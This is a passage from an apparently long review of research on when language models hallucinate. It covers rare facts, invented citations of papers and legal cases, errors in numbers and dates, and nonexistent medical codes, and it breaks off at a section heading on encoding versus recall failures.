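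Giordano and Razniewski's prompt encouraged this behaviour. It suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps five or ten for less popular ones, and it instructed models to return an empty list if they did not know the subject. When the researchers asked for much shorter lists, 66% of GPT-5.4's statements were supported, compared with 52% to 55% for long lists. The supported share was also higher when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote less. At low reasoning effort, it returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects, and 71% of its statements were supported. At high effort, it returned nothing for only 15 and made about twice as many statements per subject, but only 54% were supported.

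GPT-5.4 also seems more likely than DeepSeek to give no answer. Given 100 subjects that do not exist, it made 213 statements about 22 of them, whereas DeepSeek made 1,944 statements about 43. GPT-5.4 also returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes it less likely to discuss individuals, which would raise its precision on obscure people without any gain in knowledge.

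An unsupported statement is not necessarily false. Across the 20 models in the main experiment, the sources contradicted only 7% of sampled statements and neither confirmed nor contradicted another 44%. Twenty documents cover a smaller share of what people have written about a famous subject than about an obscure one, so true statements about famous subjects may be more likely to lack support. That could explain GPT-5.4's decline, and it would also mean that DeepSeek's accuracy rises more steeply with popularity than the table suggests. Even the least popular subjects here were not very obscure, because each had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements.

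Results for American companies also complicate the link between rarity and error. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) found that models were more likely to give the right revenue for larger companies, but also more likely to hallucinate about them. Both can happen if models attempt more questions about firms they recognise. They would then make more errors per question asked about large firms, even if the answers they gave about small firms were less reliable. Some facts about large companies may also be rare, since a company's revenue from 15 years ago appears in the news less often than its current revenue.

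Larger models may now err mostly on the obscure details of famous subjects. *KGHaluBench* (2026) separated failures to recognise a subject from errors about its details. Recognition failures fell from 55% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 12% for larger commercial models, but errors about details fell much less. About 40% of the better models' responses contained a single false fact. Sorting questions by how famous the subject is would miss most of this difference, because it groups obscure details of a famous person's life with the person's name and occupation.

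GPT-5.4's precision in free lists, where it chooses which facts to include, is weak evidence about its answers to specific questions on obscure subjects. In an overview, the model can help the reader by leaving out facts it is likely to get wrong, but when someone asks what year the village school opened, it can only answer, hedge or abstain.

### Errors that frequency causes

A false claim can be common too. Many people believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and a model trained on text containing this belief could repeat it. If the falsehood appears more often than its correction, more exposure makes the error more likely. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no false claims, so their theory leaves out such errors. In a test sorted by rarity, these errors would appear among the common facts and narrow the gap in error rates between common and rare facts.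 A user who shares the misconception is also unlikely to notice the error.

Frequent associations cause a related kind of mistake. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 where the computer scientist Josef Kittler received his PhD. The answer is Cambridge, but GPT-4 named the University of Surrey, where Kittler spent most of his career. In PopQA, models often defaulted to the most common answer for a type of question, such as red when asked for a colour. As a result, questions about an obscure subject are easier when its attributes are typical, regardless of how often the fact appears.

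*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether fame itself misleads models by having them choose between two scientists, only one of whom fitted the description. Every configuration erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous, which is the opposite of what a preference for famous names would produce. One GPT configuration chose wrongly in 8% of these cases and 14% of the others, and one Claude configuration in 17% and 34%. Errors were also less frequent when at least one of the two scientists ranked in the top 1% by fame.

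The study attributes the remaining errors to learned links between a person and a particular institution, award or field, which can override the detail that determines the answer. The lower error rates for famous scientists fit the older view that models know more about common subjects. However, a choice between two names does not test for widely believed falsehoods or show what share of errors in ordinary use comes from either kind of association.

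### What would settle the question

A noisy proxy for rarity usually makes a real relationship look weaker, because it misclassifies some common facts as rare and some rare facts as common. A weak result is therefore hard to interpret. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.04 between how often a medical concept appears in hospital discharge summaries and how often models hallucinated its code, but frequency in those summaries may be a poor guide to frequency in the models' training text. A proxy can also create a false pattern if it tracks something else that makes questions hard, such as a lack of good sources.

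When a model answers nearly every question on an old test correctly, the few remaining errors may reflect faulty answer keys more than gaps in its knowledge. Published questions can also enter later training text along with their answers, which makes the facts they cover less rare. A test that showed a large gap in 2022 could therefore show a small one now even if models have not generally improved on obscure facts.

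Exact counts in open training text avoid most of these difficulties. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the full training text of OLMo 2 for names. It compared frequent subjects with subjects whose name appeared exactly once, using multiple-choice questions that random guessing would get right 25% of the time. The error rates below are the shares of questions the models got wrong.

| Size of OLMo 2 | Errors on frequent subjects | Errors on subjects named once | Ratio |
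|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 13% | 46% | 3.4 |
| 13 billion | 12% | 39% | 3.2 |
| 32 billion | 8% | 32% | 4.1 |

Larger models made fewer errors on both rare and frequent subjects, and the gap between the two error rates narrowed from 33 to 24 percentage points. But the ratio of the rare-subject error rate to the frequent-subject rate rose, because errors on frequent subjects fell by a larger proportion. If 5% of questions concerned rare subjects, a ratio of 4.1 would mean that those questions produced about 18% of errors.

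This is the clearest recent evidence that rarity in the training text itself still predicts error, though it comes from one family of fairly small models. The counts have the usual errors of exact-name searches, and they cover mentions of the subject, not of the specific fact. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can pick out the right answer, but not whether it would have invented an answer or abstained without the options. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models had stored many of the facts they got wrong but could not produce them.

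Counts from open text are less certain evidence about models trained on other data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) uses counts from Dolma, the open collection behind earlier OLMo models, to study Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 as well, although nobody outside the companies knows how much their training text overlaps with Dolma. Kandpal and colleagues found close agreement between open collections, which makes this approach reasonable for common facts. But a fact that appears once in Dolma could easily appear zero or 20 times in another company's data.

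A better test would count passages that state the fact itself, in any wording or language, and ask about it in an open question that permits abstention. It would compare the same kind of relationship at every frequency, and separate typical answers from surprising ones so that a correct default guess was not counted as knowledge. It would report right answers, errors and abstentions separately. It would need about 350 questions in each frequency group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 30% and 40%.

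Researchers could also invent facts and add each one to a model's training text once, ten times or a thousand times, choosing the number at random. Because the facts would otherwise be alike, any difference in later errors would come from repetition. Only the developer of a leading commercial model can count the training passages that mention a fact, but it could publish the counts and the test results without releasing the text.

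## Whether little-cited papers draw more false citations

Citations are unusually easy to test because a tester can check in a catalogue whether the cited paper or court case exists, instead of judging whether a web page supports a claim. The tester can also measure how well known the work is by counting the later works that cite it. False citations also do practical damage. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, cites a count of nearly 300 conference papers that contain at least one, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations.

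Some researchers give a model the title of a paper and ask who wrote it. Because they chose the paper, they know its citation count whatever the model answers. Others ask a model for references on a topic, which is closer to what users want. An invented paper has no citation count, so these researchers often compare common topics with rare ones instead.

### Naming the authors of a given paper

For their study of authorship, Zhong and colleagues randomly drew ten million records from an open catalogue of academic publications. They kept English-language papers from journals and conferences, and discarded any whose title or first author did not match Semantic Scholar, the database that supplied the citation counts. The remaining 1.92 million papers had all appeared by 2019, well before the release of the models in the study.

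The researchers sampled 9,108 papers across eight fields and 13 citation ranges. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked them to list its authors. They counted a name as correct if the surname and first initial matched.

Their main measure counts missing authors as well as false ones. Suppose a paper has five authors, and a model names three of them and adds two people who didn't write it. The true and generated lists together contain seven different names, of which two are false and two are missing from the model's list, so the error is 4/7, or 57%. If the model had named only the three correct authors, the error would still have been 40%, because two were missing.

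Only the false names are hallucinations, so the share of generated names that are false is the more relevant figure. In the example with two strangers, this share is 40%. Zhong and colleagues also calculated it, and it followed the same trend as their main measure. The table gives the average share for the three models in some of the citation ranges.

| Citations | Share of all papers | Generated names that were false |
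|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98% |
| 9–16 | 12.0% | 95% |
| 33–64 | 10.7% | 93% |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 86% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.1% | 58% |
| More than 4,096 | 0.01% | 24% |

The error rate barely falls across the citation counts that most papers have. A paper with 33 to 64 citations has more citations than over three quarters of the collection, yet 93% of the names the models gave for such papers were false. The steep fall comes mostly above 500 citations, which fewer than one paper in 200 reaches, so nearly the whole scientific literature is too rarely cited for the models to do this task reliably.

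Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, did better mainly on highly cited papers. Its error on the main measure was less than half of GPT-4o's for the most cited papers, but both models got almost everything wrong for papers with up to two citations.

### Three averages from the same results

The average depends on how the tester weights the citation ranges. If all 13 ranges count equally, 79% of the generated names were false. If each range counts in proportion to its share of the 1.92 million papers, the figure rises to 95%, assuming that papers in other fields resemble those in the eight tested. The figures differ because papers with up to two citations make up 37% of the collection but fill only one of the 13 ranges.

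Researchers look for well-cited papers more often than little-cited ones, so neither average reflects what people ask about. Weighting each paper by its citations might give a better guess. With a typical citation count for each range, the weighted average is about 84%.

The 95% average over all papers conceals how much better the models do on the most famous ones, where they get about three quarters of the names right. Someone who tries a few famous papers first would overestimate the models' accuracy. That is more dangerous than underestimating it, because it encourages trust in answers about obscure papers.

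### Whether citations are what matters

Citation counts could reflect something else that makes authors hard to name. For instance, the models tended to list too many authors for papers with few, giving single-author papers an average of 2.5 names, of which 2.3 were false. Zhong and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of authors, title length, year and field. Each doubling of a paper's citations still cut the odds of an error by 34% to 36%, which would lower an 80% error rate to about 72%.

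They also tried two other prompts on DeepSeek-R1 with about 1,000 of the papers. One stressed care and accuracy, and the other told the model to answer as an experienced scholar. Neither reliably changed the relationship between citations and errors.

Error rates also differed between fields whose sampled papers had similar average citation counts. GPT-4o's average error on the main measure was 97% in materials science and 85% in physics. Zhong and colleagues suspect that many materials science papers are behind paywalls or in files that are hard to convert to text, so fewer of them reach the models.

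Zhong and colleagues checked whether well-cited papers appear more often in training text by searching two open collections for the title and first author of 6,048 papers. In the larger collection, the average number of matches rose from 0.02 for papers with up to two citations to 661 for those with more than 4,096. But in every citation range except the highest, at least half of the papers had no match. The results also depended on formatting: capitalising each word of the title cut the highest average from 661 to 18. The check supports using citation counts to compare large groups of papers, but gives much less reason to think that the more cited of two particular papers appears more often in the text.

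### Asking a model for references

When a user asks for references on a topic, the model can choose papers it knows well. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely right, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. The median citation count was 818, compared with seven in Zhong and colleagues' collection. The model's freedom to choose papers probably explains much of the difference between Niimi's 17% and the far higher error rates on authorship.

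Even among these well-known papers, accuracy rose with citation count. Niimi measured how closely each generated record matched the true one and found that this similarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. Niimi left invented papers out of the calculation, so the result does not depend on treating them as papers with no citations. Niimi places a turning point at around 90 citations and a plateau near 1,200, above which GPT-4.1 reproduced records almost word for word.

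Those thresholds come from about 80 papers and apply to papers the model chose to mention. When Zhong and colleagues chose the papers, GPT-4o still got most author names wrong for papers with 1,025 to 2,048 citations. An earlier version of Niimi's study, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), also notes that the required output format effectively ruled out "I don't know". GPT-4.1 could leave a doubtful detail blank but could not easily list fewer than five papers.

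Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) also found more invented references on less-studied topics. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, they had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, which has a vast literature, 28% on binge eating disorder, and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three.

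For each disorder, GPT-4o wrote one general review and one on digital treatments. For binge eating disorder, 17% of the references in the general review were invented, compared with 46% in the specialised one. For body dysmorphic disorder, the general review had the higher share, at 32% compared with 24%. Each percentage comes from a single review, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

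### A formula for model size and topic

Smith, Shock and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026). They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and evaluated the 8,913 references they received. The topics covered six subjects at four levels of detail, from "energy", which has 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", which has 32.

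An automated service, SourceVerify, compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with online catalogues. Matching details raised the reference's authenticity score, and contradictions lowered it. A language model then rated how relevant the reference was to the topic. Smith and colleagues multiplied authenticity by relevance to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.86 for authenticity but only 0.69 for quality because some of its references were genuine but not fully on topic, so a low quality score does not always mean a false citation.

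Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of 16 models with known sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the quality is σ(2.96 + 1.84 − 5.19) = σ(−0.39) ≈ 0.40.

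The formula comes from the idea that a model stores more facts than it can keep fully separate, so they interfere with one another. On this account, facts that appear often leave a stronger signal, larger models have less interference, and a model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference. Smith and colleagues say their data are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others.

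Straight lines give a simpler approximation. In the Llama family, quality rose by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in model size. Across all 16 models, it rose by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in the number of works on the topic. A model with a quality of 0.50 would reach 0.72 if it were ten times larger, or 0.58 on a topic with ten times as many works. The table compares these estimates with the fitted curve.

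| Starting quality | Tenfold larger model, line | Tenfold larger model, curve | Tenfold commoner topic, line | Tenfold commoner topic, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The straight lines average over the steep middle of the curve and its flat ends, so they understate the improvement from a quality of 0.50, overstate it near the bottom and top, and can predict a quality above 1. On the curve, making a topic ten times as common improves quality about as much as doubling the model's size.

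At the bottom of the curve, Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, produced 215 references, of which only 22 could be verified. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. In the middle, models often recalled a real paper but got some details wrong. At the top, references were mostly genuine, and greater size brought smaller gains.

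### How much the formula explains

Model size explains 42% of the variation in quality among the 16 models, and the number of works on a topic explains a further 18%. Differences in training, among other things, presumably explain the rest. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 0.32, while the larger Gemma 3 27B scored 0.22. Smith and colleagues warn that they treated results from the same model or topic as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

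The verification service seems reliable, but its errors could bias the results. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of its ratings, and it never marked a fabricated reference as real. All 17 disagreements were over real papers that it failed to confirm, and each reference contained a mistake. If the service fails to confirm obscure papers more often, the results overstate the effect of rarity. Smith co-founded the company behind the service, so the other four authors carried out this check.

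A bigger problem is that the common topics were also broader. Almost any real paper on energy satisfies a request for energy references, so a model can list the most famous ones. A model asked for references on preventing school dropout in rural areas has to recall ten papers from a very small literature. Even if it could recall each paper equally well in both fields, it would do better on energy.

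Comparing the citation counts of correctly recalled papers avoids some of this difficulty, because all the models were given the same topics. The median count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the larger ones generally had lower medians. Larger models evidently recall papers that are less prominent, much as newer ChatGPT models cite less prominent court cases than GPT-3.5 did.

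The number of works on a topic may have less effect on citation quality in the strongest models. Quality rose with that number for 37 of the 38 models, and the median rank correlation was 0.55. But the correlation was only 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest average quality, 0.85. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the curve flattening at the top, where quality differs little between topics. With ten references per topic, chance could easily obscure such small differences.

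Smith and colleagues highlight that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. That pair is not typical, since the model's results across all 24 topics showed almost no trend. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the dropout topic, although the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are more than 20 times the size of the largest model tested and far outside the range to which the researchers fitted the formula.

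### Legal citations

Court cases allow a similar test, because lawyers also track which cases later judgments cite. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts. They asked four models questions such as who wrote the majority opinion and whether the court upheld the earlier decision. On questions with a checkable answer, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on appeals court cases and worst on district court cases.

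Some of the difference between courts may come from the questions. One question was which court had decided a case, given its citation. Supreme Court decisions appear in their own series of reports, so the citation identifies the court. But an appeals case could come from any of 13 courts, and a district case from any of 94.

Comparing Supreme Court cases avoids this problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by their importance in the citation network and found that models made fewer errors on the more prominent ones. For three of the four models, errors fell much more steeply above about the 90th percentile of prominence. As with scientific papers, the models did much better on a small, famous minority than on the rest.

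Prominence among lawyers did not always predict the models' accuracy, however. The models did worst on cases from the District of Columbia Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential appeals court. On Supreme Court cases, they erred most often on the oldest and newest decisions and least often on those from the 1950s and 1960s.

More recent results suggest that models know statutes better than individual cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), models including GPT-4o and o3 wrote exam answers, and an annotator checked every law and precedent they mentioned. The hallucination rate was 14.8% for laws and 66.9% for precedents. This may be because judgments and textbooks cite the same statutes repeatedly, while most precedents get far less attention. The models mentioned laws and precedents least often in criminal procedure,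 where the rate reached 41.4%.

The best current models have almost stopped inventing statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026) had 33 models answer Thai legal questions from memory and checked whether each cited section existed. All 13 proprietary models and two open DeepSeek models invented sections at rates at or near zero. Some smaller models still invented many, including Qwen3-8B, which made up 19.2% of the sections it cited.

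This is strong evidence that false citations can be avoided without search, but we can learn little from it about the rarest laws. The check left out ministerial regulations and some repealed laws because citations to them could not be verified against the collection of statutes. A cited section can also be real but irrelevant to the question.

For US cases, the ChatGPT results from Liu and colleagues show no such steady improvement. But they count false citations among the cases a model cited, and an invented case has no prominence to measure. They therefore cannot show whether attempts to cite obscure cases produce false citations more often than attempts to cite landmark cases.

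### Answering from memory

Zhong and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both had models answer without search, using prompts that asked only for a list. Many current products can look references up, and with a good catalogue, finding out who wrote an uncited paper may be no harder than finding out who wrote a famous one. Error rates measured without search are therefore a poor estimate of what users of those products see. Search does not guarantee a correct answer, however. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation in which legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

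The ban on abstaining may matter as much. Zhong and colleagues did not test how many errors an "unknown" option would prevent, but GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA when it was not told to guess. If newer models abstained similarly when asked about little-cited papers, most of the false names would become abstentions, though users would still have to find the real authors elsewhere.

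## Errors in figures, dates and codes

Like citations, birth dates, drug doses, population figures and hospital diagnosis codes are exact details that a model may get wrong even when it is otherwise accurate on the subject. There are good reasons to expect these errors, but few recent studies measure how often each kind of claim is false.

### Why exact details are harder

A model can often infer a general statement from other facts it has learned. If it has learned that someone was a Victorian engineer, it can infer the century of birth and perhaps the country, but not the day, which follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example of such facts in their theory.

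An exact date can also be wrong in more ways than a year can. A century contains 100 years but about 36,500 days, most of them equally plausible. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) found that models got years right more often than months or days. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) uses the same difference in precision to separate familiarity with a person from knowledge of precise details. Its dataset gives dates and places of birth and death, at several levels of precision, for 1,640 people whom Wikipedia treats as central to an encyclopedia.

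A small chance of error in each digit makes an error somewhere in the code much more likely. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each digit of a seven-digit code right, independently of the others, it would get the whole code right only about 70% of the time.

A wrong figure that resembles the right one is also hard to spot. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 375 wrong answers to numerical questions in the benchmark HaluEval and found that most had the same number of digits as the right answer. The benchmark's developers deliberately induced these errors, so the errors may not be typical.

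Whether a near miss counts as an error depends on the grading rules. One model answered 2,111,532 when asked how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The correct figure was 2,111,578, so the answer counted as wrong under SimpleQA's original rules. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) replaced those rules with an acceptable range for each numerical answer, usually 1% or 5% either side, but still required an exact match for small counts. The change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points, or about 20 of the 1,073 questions then in the test. About 200 questions had numerical answers, so roughly one in ten of those went from wrong to right with no change to the model.

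### Errors by kind of claim

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) gives the most detailed recent breakdown of errors. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory, in six or seven sentences each. A second model checked each claim against the guidelines. The researchers then reviewed every claim it flagged, and a doctor confirmed 59 distinct errors.

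| Kind of error | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold, dose or other number | 25 | 42% |
| Wrong strength or direction of a recommendation | 14 | 24% |
| Wrong official grade for a recommendation or its evidence | 8 | 14% |
| Right statement applied to the wrong group of patients | 6 | 10% |
| Guideline cited for something it does not contain | 6 | 10% |

These percentages are shares of all errors, so they do not show how often each kind of claim was wrong. Numbers account for 42% of the errors, but if they also made up 42% of the claims, they would be as reliable as the rest. Masimov and colleagues do not report how many claims of each kind the answers contained. The share of numerical claims was probably high, because heart guidelines contain many thresholds and the prompt asked for them and ruled out hedging.

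The breakdown is better evidence that errors in such answers tend to be small. The doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checking model had accepted and found five wrong. Two gave a threshold for a rapid heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Another wrongly excluded 130 from a target range for blood pressure.

In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled the words and phrases in 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023. Numbers had the highest hallucination rate, at 36%, but this was only slightly above the rates for common nouns (34%) and proper nouns (31%). The rate for prepositions was 12%. A word's position in the sentence made more difference than whether it was a number or a noun. The rate was 9% for the first six words of a sentence and 36% for the last six, where writers often put specific details. In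 one sentence, the model gave the right date of birth but the wrong birthplace.

The difference is larger in real conversations, but it is by topic rather than by kind of claim. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 31% of 800 responses. The rate was 60% for both dates and calendars and maths and number problems. Many of those questions require calculation, so a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the model lacked a fact. The study also counts contradictions of the user's input, which make up about a third of its cases.

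*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quizzes, found that models did relatively badly when the answer was a number, while people did only slightly worse than usual. But many of these questions involved counting, such as how many US states have a coastline, so a model could know every state's geography and still miscount.

Automatic graders add to the uncertainty because claims containing numbers are hard to check. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) attributes this to the need to match time spans, units and denominators. In the cardiology study, only 47% of the checking model's 606 flags were genuine hallucinations. Another 39% were the checker's own mistakes, and most of the rest were claims that agreed with another source or another version of the guidelines. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice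 as many hallucinations as the study confirmed.

The recent evidence is therefore too limited to rank numbers, dates, names, doses and statutory references by error rate. The clearest comparisons are between different kinds of facts about the same subject. Claude Opus 5, for example, did far better on African countries' culture than on their statistics. Codes allow an even closer comparison, because a tester can check them against an official list.

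### Codes that do not exist

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* tested whether models could assign codes from SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary that gives each medical concept a number. The researchers used 272 discharge summaries, the reports hospitals write when patients leave, and set aside 68 for testing. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four versions of the task.

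In the first version, the researchers marked the medical phrases and the model only had to supply codes. In the second, it also had to find the phrases and give their exact positions in the text. In the third, it could quote each phrase instead of giving its position. In the fourth, which used retrieval, the model quoted the phrases, a program found the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model chose among them.

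The study counted a code as hallucinated if it did not exist in the March 2025 US edition of the vocabulary. In the table, the first figure is the share of a model's codes that were hallucinated, and the second is the same share with repeated codes counted only once.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases marked | 14% / 38% | 14% / 34% | 19% / 53% |
| Model gives positions | 12% / 19% | 14% / 42% | 19% / 55% |
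| Model quotes phrases | 14% / 28% | 11% / 25% | 18% / 35% |
| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of the codes did not exist. GPT-5.2's figures in the second row overstate its performance, because it found only 9% of the phrases it should have coded.

Models also choose real codes that differ from the expected one. When the researchers marked the phrases, Opus chose the expected code 45% of the time, a real but different one 41% of the time, and an invented one 14% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose the expected code 30% of the time and a real but different one 56% of the time. Some of these real codes were close to the expected one, such as a general code for a blood test instead of the code for that test on serum. Others would put a false diagnosis or procedure in a patient's record, and a search of the official list would not reveal the mistake.

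The invented codes are easier to catch. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, calculated from the other digits, and in most settings it was wrong in more than 99% of the hallucinated codes. A short program could reject those codes without looking them up. GPT-5.2 also sometimes used codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests, and a few of these were correct in LOINC.

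A model may also decline to give a code instead of inventing one. *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)* describes an earlier test in which GPT-3.5-turbo returned codes for 100 terms from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do, and got three right. GPT-4-turbo consistently refused, responding that it had no access to the database.

### Averaging over outputs or over distinct codes

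The two figures in each cell differ because real codes recur more often than invented ones. Suppose a model writes the correct code for high blood pressure 80 times and 20 other codes once each, and ten of those 20 are invented. Invented codes then make up 10% of its 100 outputs but 48% of its 21 distinct codes. In Sonnet's results for the second task, a real code appeared on average about five times as often as an invented one.

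A hospital needs the share of all outputs that are invented to work out how many invented entries its records contain. Someone reviewing a list of every code in use needs the share of distinct codes that are invented, since each code takes about the same effort to look up.

The higher figure counts each distinct invented code separately, and a model can invent many codes for one common concept, so the figure is not the error rate on rare concepts. The phrases that most often drew invented codes were abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV and MCH, which describe red blood cells. A model that coded MCH 30 times and invented 15 different codes for it would add 15 items to the list of distinct hallucinations while failing on only one concept. To find out how many concepts a model fails on, a tester has to calculate an error rate for each concept and then average those rates.

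### What retrieval changed

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes. GPT-5.2 produced none, and each Claude model produced one. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) also found that, for a vocabulary used in primary care, most of the 33 models tested invented almost no codes when choosing from search results.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. Coverage, the share of reference items that a model found, was 32–55% when models quoted phrases and coded them from memory, and fell to 23–25% with retrieval. But the overlap between the text the models coded and the reference coding, averaged over concepts, rose from 5–9% to 12–15%. With retrieval, the models missed most of the reference coding by either measure. A likely cause is that the search compared names, and an abbreviation such as MCH looks little like the test's full name, so the right concept may not have been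 among the five candidates the model could choose from.

The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, and they used that system to revise the reference answers. They acknowledge that this favours their product, so the study is weak evidence of how far general models trail specialised ones. The rates of invented codes are more trustworthy because they are based on the official list rather than the company's annotations.

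### Whether frequency explains the invented codes

The models invented codes only slightly more often for rarer concepts. The researchers used the company's software to count concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries, then compared each concept's frequency with how often the models invented a code for it. The correlation was −0.04, so frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. The models were no more likely to invent codes for unusual wordings and misspellings than for common phrases, and only slightly more likely to do so for more specific concepts (a correlation of 0.09).

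This weak correlation counts against a simple account in which models err on whatever is uncommon, but some of the weakness may come from the measurement. A typical concept appeared only two or three times in the collection, so its error rate is very imprecise, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The study also counted only invented codes, so a real but wrong code for a rare concept would not add to the correlation.

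The larger problem is that the study counted how often the concept appeared, not how often its code did. Doctors write "MCV" constantly but have no reason to add its SNOMED CT code. A model's training data could therefore mention the test thousands of times and hardly ever include the code.

Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, studied the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and symptoms. On average, a term appeared about 30,900 times in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, but its code appeared only about once. GPT-4o gave the right code for 9% of the 18,988 terms. How often a code was used in papers and databases was among the best predictors of whether a model would get it right. Models were right 0.3% of the time for terms that nobody had used to annotate a disease, and about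 15% of the time for the others.

*From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) compared two labels for the same genes. The gene for tumor protein p53, for example, has the symbol TP53, which resembles its name, and the number HGNC:11998, which does not. GPT-4o gave the right symbol for 98.7% of genes and the right number for 8.5%. The model's familiarity with the genes cannot explain this difference. But the symbols appear in the archive an average of about 9,300 times each, compared with once for the numbers, so the comparison does not show whether resemblance to the name or frequency matters more.

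In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 600 pairs of gene names and symbols and 600 pairs of gene names and numeric codes, showing it every pair 100 times. The model then gave the right symbol for 99% of the genes it had trained on, but the right code for only 1%. On genes left out of the training, its accuracy rose from about 84% to 87% with symbols and barely improved with codes. Symbols follow a pattern that the model could apply to new genes, but the codes are arbitrary, so it had to memorise each pair.

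Even after 100 exposures to each code, the model knew only 44% of the Gene Ontology codes and 21% of those for signs and symptoms. Pericharla and colleagues attribute this difference largely to how often the codes appeared in the model's original training data. Their method adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so 100 exposures may have taught the model less than 100 would in its original training.

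These results support a narrower account of rarity, that errors depend on how often the name and the code appear together in the training text. This account fits the errors on common blood tests, but the evidence comes from other vocabularies and older models. Testing it on SNOMED CT would require counting how often each code appears beside its name in an open model's training text.

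## Whether rare facts are missing from the model or hard to reach

A model can get a rare fact wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but cannot produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, call the first an encoding failure and the second a recall failure. Users can't tell them apart, but developers would have to fix them differently. To fix encoding failures, they need more text about the subject or a larger model. To fix recall failures, they might only need to improve the training after pretraining, or give the model more thinking time, in which it writes out intermediate text before it answers. If most errors on rare facts were recall failures, developers could correct many of them in models they already have.

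### Why a model might not store a rare fact

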